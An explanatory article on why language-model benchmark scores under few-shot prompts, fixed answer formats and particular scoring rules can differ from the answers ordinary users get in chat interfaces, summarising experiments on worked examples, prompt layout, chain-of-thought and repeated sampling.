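# What language models know under few-shot prompting and what ordinary users get from a chat interface

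## Few-shot prompts, chat interfaces and the gap between them

A few-shot prompt gives a language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, several example questions with their answers before the question it has to answer. Researchers have often used such prompts to measure what models know. Most people have never written one. They open a website or an app, type a sentence or part of one, and read the reply.

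A model can do much better with a few-shot prompt than in a chat interface, or the reverse, so its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) may be a poor guide to the answers an ordinary user gets. Some test formats understate how well the model does in a chat, because they limit it to a single letter where a chat would leave it room to work through the problem.

### How a language model comes to answer a question

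A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the output is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Careful testers therefore run each prompt more than once and average the results.

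Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model has a great many facts stored in its weights, but nothing in this training marks a question as a request for an answer. Given the line "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?", a base model may well continue with "Which planet has the most moons?" That is a good prediction, because one quiz question often follows another in ordinary text, but it doesn't answer the question.

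Solved examples avoid this problem. If the text contains five questions, each followed by its answer, the most likely continuation after a sixth question is an answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made few-shot evaluation standard and established its terms. A few-shot prompt gives the model several solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests, which was as many as GPT-3 could process at once. A zero-shot prompt gives it an instruction or a question and no examples. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights.

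Brown and colleagues also thought that leaving out the examples could be "unfairly hard". A person told only to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would not know which columns to include. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. For a factual question, recognition seems the better description. Five solved questions on other subjects can show the model what sort of reply should follow, but they do not contain the length of Jupiter's day, so that fact must already be in the weights.

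A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further, on sample conversations and on judgements of its replies, until it reliably answers a question asked without examples. Some chat models, known as reasoning models, also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. The public now uses chat models almost entirely, so solved examples are mostly no longer needed to get an answer, but the test format that includes them is still in use.

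Developers and most evaluators reach a chat model through an API, a programming interface that lets their software send text to the model and get text back. They control many of the settings. The public uses a chat interface, which consists of a website or app and the software around the model. The provider puts a system prompt, a set of instructions the user usually never sees, before the user's message. It may also add web search, notes from earlier conversations, safety filters, or a mechanism that chooses which version of the model responds.

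### One question in three forms

Here is an invented question as a five-example, letter-only prompt. The layout follows a template that *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took from HELM, a public leaderboard.

```
Reply with one letter and nothing else.

Here are some astronomy questions, each with four options and its answer.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus  B. Mercury  C. Mars  D. Earth
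Answer: B

Which of these is a moon of Mars?
A. Titan  B. Europa  C. Io  D. Phobos
Answer: D

What does a light-year measure?
A. Distance  B. Time  C. Brightness  D. Mass
Answer: A

What keeps the planets in orbit around the Sun?
A. Magnetism  B. Friction  C. Gravity  D. Air pressure
Answer: C

Which galaxy contains the Solar System?
A. Andromeda  B. The Milky Way  C. Triangulum  D. The Whirlpool
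Answer: B

Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?
A. Mercury  B. Earth  C. Jupiter  D. Neptune
Answer:
```

The plain question drops the examples and the demand for a letter:

> Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day: Mercury, Earth, Jupiter or Neptune?

And a user in a hurry, with the same question in mind, might type:

> whats the fastest planet

The right answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours. A program can score a reply to the letter-only prompt by checking whether it is "C", and leaderboards use the format in large part because this is so easy. The format also prevents the model from writing anything before its answer, which hardly matters for Jupiter but could matter a lot for a sum in several steps. The plain question produces a sentence or a paragraph, and someone then has to work out which option it matches. Chang and colleagues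 used a second language model to do this.

The hurried message causes a different problem because it leaves out which kind of speed the user means. Mercury moves fastest along its orbit and Jupiter spins fastest, so "Mercury" is a fair reply to the message as written but the wrong answer for this user, who meant spin. The model may be able to answer either question correctly when it is stated in full.

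### Five scores and four differences

Take one set of questions, one model and one rule for what counts as correct. Five scores are then possible, each a percentage of the questions:

- **B, the best-prompt score:** the model's score through the API with the best prompt the evaluator has found, solved examples included if they help.
- **A, the API score:** its score when the plain question, fully worded, goes through the API.
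- **C, the chat-interface score:** its score when somebody enters those same words in the chat interface, in a fresh conversation.
- **R, the reply score:** the share of questions on which the model's last answer is right when a real person, holding the question in mind, converses with it in their own way. A conversation in which the model never gives a clear answer counts as wrong.
- **U, the user score:** the share of questions on which the person's own final answer is right.

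The whole gap between test and user is B − U, and it splits exactly:

B − U = (B − A) + (A − C) + (C − R) + (R − U)

A, C and R each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel whatever the five numbers are. The four terms are, in order, the prompt difference, the interface difference, the conversation difference and the decision difference. The last covers whatever happens between the model's reply and the answer the person settles on.

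The numbers in this table are invented.

| Score | Invented value | Step to the next score | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, best prompt | 90% | prompt difference | +4 |
| A, plain question through the API | 86% | interface difference | +3 |
| C, plain question through the chat interface | 83% | conversation difference | +18 |
| R, replies to a real user | 65% | decision difference | −5 |
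| U, user's final answer | 70% | | |
| **Whole gap, B − U** | | | **+20** |

Most of the loss in this made-up case occurs when people put the question in their own words. They then recover a little of it because some of them notice that the reply does not fit what they wanted to know. A team that measured only B and A would report a gap of four points and might conclude that the way of asking hardly matters. Measuring only B and U would give the team the right total but not show where the loss occurred.

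Any of the four differences can be negative. The conversation difference can be negative because users can ask follow-up questions that lead the model to correct itself, and the decision difference can be negative because users can reject replies they know are wrong. The interface difference can be negative if, for example, web search in the product supplies facts that the bare model gets wrong.

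The prompt difference can be surprising, because on new questions a "best" prompt can score lower than the plain question. Its lead during tuning may be partly luck, which does not carry over. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to choose their prompts on one part of the questions and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score.

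A more common reason is that nobody looked for the best prompt. Many published scores come from one fixed template and are used as B anyway. Suppose the published figure in the invented case came from a letter-only template that scored 60%. The prompt difference would then be −26 points and the whole gap −10, so users would seem to do better than the model's own test result, even though nothing about the product or its users had changed.

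The sum works only if all five scores use the same questions, model and scoring rule, and hardly any study collects all five. Studies usually measure one or two of the differences, or several combined. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the API and the chatbot interface, which isolates the interface difference about as well as an outsider can. Chang and colleagues tested models alone, with and without solved examples, and then had people put the same questions to those models. Participants used a chat window built by the researchers instead of the commercial product, so the study doesn't measure C. Adding the interface difference from one study to the conversation difference from another gives at best a rough guess, since the models and questions differ.

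The split also depends on the order of the steps. The five examples might have a different effect when pasted into the chat interface than when sent through the API. The order used here starts with the laboratory setup and changes one thing at a time until it matches the user's.

### What a model can do and what a user receives

Which of the five scores matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know, such as what a model can do in skilled hands or what a typical user receives. The Network's guidance covers both questions. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of should be "eliciting its best performance under the right conditions", with a prompt that suits that model. To judge its usefulness in, for instance, a customer-facing application, the evaluator should bring the prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty close to real use. The Network states explicitly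 that elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, need not always aim for the upper bound.

Safety evaluators mostly do try to measure what a model can do for a skilled user. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute explained in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that without serious elicitation, a tester may underestimate what skilled or malicious users could accomplish. Its methods include giving the model a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. These methods deliberately go far beyond a half-sentence typed into an app, because someone who wants to break into a computer network may spend weeks on it and needs to succeed only once. Even skilled users vary, and the institute points out that malicious actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge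 and computing power.

What a model can do and what a user gets from it can differ widely. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, each independent of the others. A user who asks once has a 20% chance of getting a correct answer. Someone who can make ten attempts and recognise a correct answer has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of getting at least one. Most people with a medical or legal question cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they cannot achieve the higher success rate by asking repeatedly.

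Measuring a model's upper limit and measuring typical use also require different experiments. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that large samples are needed only for measuring average performance. To find the upper limit, a few hard tasks may be enough, with a person removing obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a failed server. Removing these obstacles makes sense when measuring an upper limit, but it would ruin a study of typical use, because ordinary users run into them.

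*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Repeated success is good evidence of competence, but failure is much harder to interpret because the model may lack the fact or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. A safety evaluator therefore cannot be reassured by a low score until someone has tried hard to raise it.

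Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) commit to matching both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers and the context in which the companies expect people to use the model. Context here means things like the tools and software around the model, so a company could meet that standard without ever finding out how the model responds to a casually typed question such as "whats the fastest planet".

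The user score is the relevant number for a consumer. A person deciding whether to rely on a chatbot for a tax question will ask in their own words, probably once, and then act on what they took from the reply. Ideally, the user score is reported beside the score the same people reach with the resources they would otherwise use. The difference between the two is the uplift. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term "field testing" for evaluations in which people interact with an application in realistic settings. The Network's guidance covers only automated evaluations of models and excludes studies of human uplift. An automated test with realistic prompts can estimate the chat-interface score, but measuring the reply score and the user score requires a person in the conversation, or a program that convincingly simulates one.

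## Experiments that add worked examples to the prompt

In 2020, solved examples in the prompt doubled GPT-3's score on one set of factual questions. With recent chat models, examples usually change the score by only a few points, and in school mathematics they can lower it. These experiments provide evidence about the prompt difference (B − A), the change in score from the evaluator's best prompt to the plain question. For strong models, that difference now looks small on the tasks researchers have tested.

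### Factual recall in early models

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three sets of factual questions without giving it any documents to consult. One set, TriviaQA, contains quiz questions. The other two, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, contain questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Question set | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
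| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |

The researchers drew the examples at random from separate training questions, so the examples would rarely have contained the fact needed to answer the test question. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in the two search-engine sets, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and that the examples let the model adapt.

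The scoring method probably accounts for part of the rise. A program compares the model's answer with a short reference answer, and it can mark a correct reply wrong for having a few extra words. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, reports a similar jump on Natural Questions, from 10.1% with no examples to 20.1% with one. Even with examples in the prompt, Gopher tended to add extra information, and the scoring program marked many of its correct answers wrong. A person would have accepted those answers. To the extent that examples merely taught a model to be brief, the higher score doesn't mean that a human reader would get more correct answers.

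GPT-3's multiple-choice results give some support to this reading. Brown and colleagues scored these questions by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the text of each option, so a rambling answer could not lower its score. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4% without examples and 51.5% with several. But on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, examples raised the score from 57.6% to 65.4%.

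Researchers already knew that an unsuitable prompt could hide a model's knowledge of a fact. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in a missing word. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the correct answer, second. Given "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first.

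The test covered 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's religion or a musician's record label, with one handwritten fill-in-the-blank sentence for each kind. The researchers collected alternative sentences from Wikipedia and translated the originals into German and back to make others. The smaller of two BERT models filled 31.1% of the blanks correctly with the handwritten sentences, 34.1% with the best single alternative for each kind of fact, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of several. Counting a fact as known if any one of the sentences produced the right answer raised the figure to 52.6%.

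Jiang and colleagues concluded that the score from any one prompt is only a lower bound on what a model knows. That seems right as a warning against reading too much into a failure, but a model that guesses differently under each of dozens of prompts will sometimes guess correctly, so the 52.6% probably includes some luck. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact, such as French for every question about a native language, would have scored 22.0%. The model may also know some facts that no prompt anyone tries will bring out.

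### What a model takes from the examples

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested what examples contribute if they rarely contain the answer. They ran six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, in two ways each. The tasks came from 26 datasets and all involved labeling a text or choosing among options. A prompt normally contained 16 examples.

The researchers then replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so a prompt might label a glowing film review "negative". Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The average drop was 2.6 points on labelling tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most cases, the models still did far better than with no examples.

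With two possible labels, about half of randomly chosen labels will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type they report, the models kept between 92% and 100% of the gain from correct examples. In the fourth, GPT-J on labelling tasks, performance fell by nearly 10 points but was still better than with no examples.

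Other changes lowered scores much more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, the models did about as well as they had without examples, or worse. A model apparently learns from the examples what kind of text to expect, which answers the task permits and how to lay out a reply. Its ability to match labels to texts comes mostly from training.

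This also helps explain why using more than eight examples added little in these tests. A few film reviews are presumably enough to show a model that the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative".

Correct labels still matter in some cases. On sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points, and Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that systematically reversing the labels reduced performance substantially. Min and colleagues ran GPT-3 on only six of the datasets, and none of their tasks required a free-text answer. Their results show that a model often gains a great deal even from an incorrect example, but do not rule out that it can also learn from correct ones.

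GPT-3's results on LAMBADA show especially clearly how examples convey a format. The test requires a model to supply the last word of a passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a base model may continue the sentence instead. In Brown and colleagues' 2020 tests, several fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because one was not enough to reveal the pattern. The smallest model in the family lost almost 20 points with several examples.

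### Order and calibration

In early models, the order of the examples could greatly affect accuracy, though it should matter little if examples mainly convey the task and the format. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film-review snippets, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, the same as guessing between two labels.

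A good order of examples also did not carry over from one model to another. The same order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on a version about half the size. Adding more examples raised accuracy, but it still varied widely between orders. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. The full GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

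With most of the bad example orders, the model gave nearly every text the same label. Zhao and colleagues argued in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that the prompt itself can bias a model towards certain answers, such as the label of the last example. Their remedy, calibration, measures this bias and corrects for it.

The tester first puts a meaningless text such as "N/A" where the review would go. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 80% and "negative" 20%. A meaningless review should favour neither label, so for each real review the tester divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless text. A review that gets 70% for "positive" and 30% for "negative" then scores 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 for "positive" and 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 for "negative", so the correction changes its label from "positive" to "negative".

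Calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples in the prompt, and from 43.9% to 73.9% with none. The second gain is more informative here because it shows that, even without examples, GPT-3 could evidently sort news far better than its original zero-shot score suggested. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, calibration left GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy unchanged at 57.8%. Lu and colleagues also found that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples after calibration.

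Someone using a chat interface cannot apply this correction, because the interface shows the reply but not the probabilities behind it. Evaluators cannot treat a few-shot score as a fixed property of a model, because a published score based on a single order of examples may partly reflect luck. *Order Matters* (2025), which compares the effect of ordering examples with the effect of choosing them, reports that good orders remain hard to find.

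### Medprompt and the reasoning model o1

Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers built around GPT-4 in 2023, was something of a high point for elaborate prompting. Nori, Lee and colleagues described it in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* and tested it mainly on medical exam questions.

GPT-4 first solved a large stock of practice questions and wrote out its reasoning. Software discarded the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For each new examination question, it then searched the stock for the five most similar questions and placed them in the prompt with GPT-4's solutions. GPT-4 answered the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time to cancel any preference for an option because of its position. The most frequent answer became the final one.

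On MedQA, a set of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam, this procedure scored 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for a simple zero-shot prompt. Ordinary examples chosen at random accounted for only about 2 of those 8.5 points. The written reasoning added more than 3, choosing similar questions added about 1, and repeating the answers added nearly 2. Medprompt's result is almost purely a best-prompt score, B, because hardly anyone with a medical question has a collection of solved exam papers and software to search it.

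A year later, many of the same researchers tested the approach on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). With a plain prompt, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 had with the whole Medprompt procedure. Adding examples made its answers worse, apparently because training had already given it its own way of working through a problem. Taking a vote over several answers could still help, but it took a lot of computation.

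### Mathematics: examples that stopped helping

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) document the same reversal in more detail for school mathematics. They compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH set. They tested openly available chat models from several developers, including the Qwen2.5 series with up to 72 billion parameters.

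The examples seemed to help on GSM8K because of a scoring error. The zero-shot prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, but common evaluation software took the last number in the reply as the answer, which was often the wrong number. When the researchers had the software read the box instead, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than the few-shot prompts.

The researchers then tried several established methods of choosing eight examples for each problem. On the stronger models, these did about as well as the zero-shot prompt or worse, with a few exceptions that the researchers attributed to chance. Solutions written by more capable models made better examples than the traditional ones but still rarely beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely reduced the performance of the largest Qwen2.5 model, so it can't have relied much on their content.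 Some older or very small models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, did benefit from examples, probably because their training had not prepared them to produce the intermediate steps unaided.

The zero-shot prompt in that study still told the model to reason step by step, which most people would not think to type. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also tested a prompt containing only the problem. They ran three 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and drew the worked examples at random from the dataset's solved problems.

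| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost almost 10 points when the prompt included worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples lowered its score by making it copy an unfamiliar style. Solutions in Mathstral's own words did far less harm, and with 16 of them in the prompt it scored 83.6%, practically the same as with none.

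Llama is an important exception for ordinary users. It scored 13 points lower when given only the problem than with the best set of examples. In one case, it first gave the wrong answer of 16 litres, then reasoned its way to the correct 15, and then confirmed its original mistake. Adding one sentence that asked for step-by-step reasoning recovered the whole loss, so Llama needed a prompt to work before answering rather than examples specifically.

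The study also shows that a scoring rule can easily make examples seem to help. With one example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own format, but the same solutions scored 86.9% when the model was then asked to state only its final number. With 16 examples, the first score rose to 81.1% because the extra examples had taught the model where to put the answer, while the second fell slightly to 84.5%.

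Mathstral scored lower on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt than without them. Its developer reported 77.1% from a few-shot test, 6.7 points below the 83.8% the model scored when given only the problem.

### Telling a model to think step by step

Two forms of chain-of-thought prompting became popular in 2022. One adds examples with written-out reasoning to the prompt, and the other adds the phrase "Let's think step by step". Older models often went straight to an answer, whereas writing out intermediate results lets a model use them in later steps. A user could get much of the benefit by adding the phrase, without preparing examples.

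Telling a model to work in steps now helps less than it did. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that many recent models already do this without being asked. In non-reasoning chat models, the instruction generally raised average performance slightly, but it also made answers more variable and sometimes led to errors on questions the model would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing in accuracy and took considerably longer to reply.

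Results on labelling tasks are similar for strong models but less consistent for small ones. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on five such tasks, without examples in the prompt. Asking GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, to answer step by step changed its accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.7 points and roughly doubled the amount of text it processed. When the task was detecting sarcasm in tweets, the same instruction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 32.1% to 58.6% but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 77.5% to 56.2%, so one piece of advice about prompts is unlikely to suit every small model.

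### Labelling tasks with four examples

Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B four examples of each task. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly.

| Task | GPT-5.2: no examples → four | Qwen3-8B: no examples → four |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 87.8% → 88.6% | 78.5% → 86.0% |
| Type of answer a question calls for | 93.0% → 93.6% | 80.2% → 77.2% |
| Positive or negative film review | 94.5% → 96.0% | 92.1% → 93.8% |
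| Irony in tweets | 85.4% → 86.7% | 49.1% → 61.7% |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 82.8% → 83.9% | 32.1% → 43.9% |

GPT-5.2 gained between 0.6 and 1.5 points here, and between 1.0 and 3.6 when it also had instructions to think step by step. Some of these gains are too small to mean much. The question-type test has 500 items, so a gain of 0.6 points is three questions.

Guo and colleagues write that the improvements Qwen3-8B gained from examples often exceeded 10%. But its accuracy rose by more than 10 points only on irony and sarcasm. On the other tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8.

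The sarcasm task has only two labels, so 32.1% is well below chance, and even with examples Qwen3-8B did not reach 50%. The model must have been applying one label much too often. Calibration corrected a similar bias in GPT-3, and the examples may have reduced it here without improving the model's understanding of sarcasm. They may also have shown the model which tweets count as sarcastic in this dataset, where the people who wrote the tweets chose the labels and an outsider can't always tell which ones they meant sarcastically.

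### What a user loses by giving no examples

Users who give a strong chat model no examples seem to lose between 0 and about 4 points on ordinary labelling tasks, if GPT-5.2 is representative. In mathematics the best estimate of the loss is zero, and pasting in somebody else's worked solutions could well make the answers worse. People who run a small model on their own computer can lose more, but asking the model to show its working may help as much as a set of examples, as it did for Llama in mathematics.

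The effect on factual recall is harder to judge, because the large gains of 2020 and 2021 came from base models and the experiments on newer chat models measured mathematics and labelling instead. There is still good reason to expect that chat users lose little by leaving examples out. Examples showed GPT-3 that it should answer the question and keep the answer short. Chat models are now trained to answer the question, and a human reader can usually cope with a longer answer. Confident examples might lead a chat model to give a definite answer where it would otherwise hedge, which could raise its score on questions where its best guess is right. But it would also give more confident wrong answers, so it isn't clear that users would be better off.

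Examples should remain useful when the user has information that the model cannot have. Someone sorting customer emails into a company's own categories knows how a "complaint" differs from a "refund request", and a few sorted emails may show the difference better than a description would. The benchmarks above mostly use categories that a model has seen many times in training, so they may understate the value of examples for such tasks.

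None of this applies to a person with a question about tax, history or a sore knee. If a strong chat model gives that person much worse answers than its test scores suggest, the lack of worked examples is unlikely to be the main reason.

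## Experiments that change the wording, answer format and scoring

Besides choosing the solved examples in a test prompt, an evaluator decides how to lay out the question, what form the answer must take and how to score the answers. These choices don't affect what the model knows, but some of them have changed its score by tens of points.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

The layout of a prompt should not affect the answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested whether it does on 53 tasks in which a model labels a text or chooses among options. They kept the solved examples fixed and varied only the formatting. For example, they could change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:" or remove its colon, replace a line break with a space, or label the options with letters or Roman numerals.

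In one task, the model had to identify which of four types of stereotype a short passage contained. Accuracy was 4.3% when the prompt used the headings "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. In another task, changing the headings from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

Most differences were much smaller. Across the Llama 2 and Falcon models tested, the median gap between the best and worst of ten randomly chosen layouts was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, the median gap was 6.4 points over 320 layouts, although the gap was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks.

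The gap between the best and worst layouts grows as testers try more of them, and a user who happens to use an average layout falls short of the best by only part of that gap. The results are a bigger problem for comparisons between models, because a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, led the other by at least two points, switching layouts put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

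### Three ways of marking one exam

Developers of nearly all language models report a score on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face ran three scoring programs on the same models and questions, and its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the scoring software.

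| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scores higher than Falcon-40B in the first two columns and lower in the third. All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt, and their prompts differed only in details such as an extra "Question:" before each item. The programs differed mainly in how they obtained an answer.

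The right answer to the question about the planet with the shortest day is C, Jupiter. Suppose a model reads the question and assigns these probabilities to the next token: "The" 40%, "C" 25%, "B" 20%, "A" 10% and "D" 3%.

- The original MMLU code compares only the four letters. C has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the mark.
- HELM has the model write its answer. The most likely token is "The", which isn't a letter, so the model gets no mark, even if it would have gone on to write "The answer is Jupiter".
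- The Harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the complete options, such as "C. Jupiter". It found each one by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. Long options tend to come out less likely than short ones, because they involve more multiplications by numbers below one, unless the tester corrects for length.

HELM's method is the closest of the three to ordinary use because it scores the text the model writes, though it is stricter than a human reader. Hugging Face points out that comparing only the four answer letters can make a weak model look better than it is, because this ignores everything else the model might have written.

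EleutherAI changed its software to match the original MMLU code, but this did not make published scores comparable. A year later, developers were still using non-standard prompts for their own MMLU results, according to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024).

### How much of the sensitivity comes from rigid scoring

If scoring software can miss a correct answer because of its form, some of the apparent effect of wording may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven chat models and six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each benchmark's prompt. The researchers scored the four open models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. They also had a second language model judge the written answers.

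The difference was very large for Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on the harder ARC science questions. When the software compared probabilities, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, and the standard deviation between prompts was only half a percentage point. The ranking of the four models also became much more consistent across prompts. The average rank correlation between pairs of prompts, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

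Option probabilities probably suit chat models badly because these models tend to open with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". The probability of a bare letter at the start of the response may have little to do with the answer that would follow. Sclar and colleagues also compared option probabilities for most of their results, so some of the spread they found may have the same cause. Rule-based scoring can work well if the rules are flexible enough. On the MATH benchmark, where the software recognised different ways of writing the same expression, rule-based scoring gave results about as stable as the judge's.

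Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt. The share was 88% for GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only 52% for Gemma-2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

On nearly half of those science questions, then, at least one rewording changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. An average over many questions can stay almost the same while individual answers change. A stable average is good enough for ranking models, but a person with one difficult question may still get a wrong answer because of how they phrased it.

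GPT-4o wrote the 12 prompts by paraphrasing a test prompt, and each one contained the whole question. The study is therefore evidence that rewording the prompt makes little difference when the question is complete, but it did not test messages that leave something out.

### Passing with sixty right answers out of a hundred

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first in the Wharton series, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each prompt. The models often gave different answers to the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero.

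A tester who collects 100 answers to each question has to decide what counts as passing a question. A model might answer one four-option question correctly 60 times and another 26 times.

| Rule for passing a question | Right in 60 of 100 | Right in 26 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | fails | fails |
| Right at least 90 times | fails | fails |
| Right at least 51 times | passes | fails |
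| Right answer is the most frequent | passes | passes if no wrong option reaches 26 |
| Right at least once | passes | passes |

A model that was right in 60 of 100 tries on every question in a test would score 100% under the majority rule and 0% under the 90% rule. A user who asked each question once would get right answers to about 60% of them.

The choice of rule also had a large effect on the real results. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions under the majority rule, 36% under the 90% rule and 30% when it had to be right every time. Meincke and colleagues found the last figure not significantly better than a random-guessing baseline of 25%. That comparison is too strict, because a guesser would score 25% only by sticking to the same option in all 100 attempts at a question. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get all 100 right.

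The scoring rule also affects whether a change of prompt seems to matter. The standard prompt told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is", followed by its choice, an instruction few users would type. Without it, GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 8.6 percentage points under the strictest rule and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. Under the majority rule, GPT-4o's pass rate fell by 1.5 points and GPT-4o mini's rose by 1.5, and neither change was statistically significant.

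The figures from Meincke and colleagues support the claim that the formatting instruction made answers more consistent without much changing how often the model was mostly right. This is narrower than their conclusion that formatting is consistently important. Software that occasionally misread a freely worded reply could produce the same pattern, because one misread reply in 100 fails a question under the strictest rule.

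### Politeness, threats and expert roles

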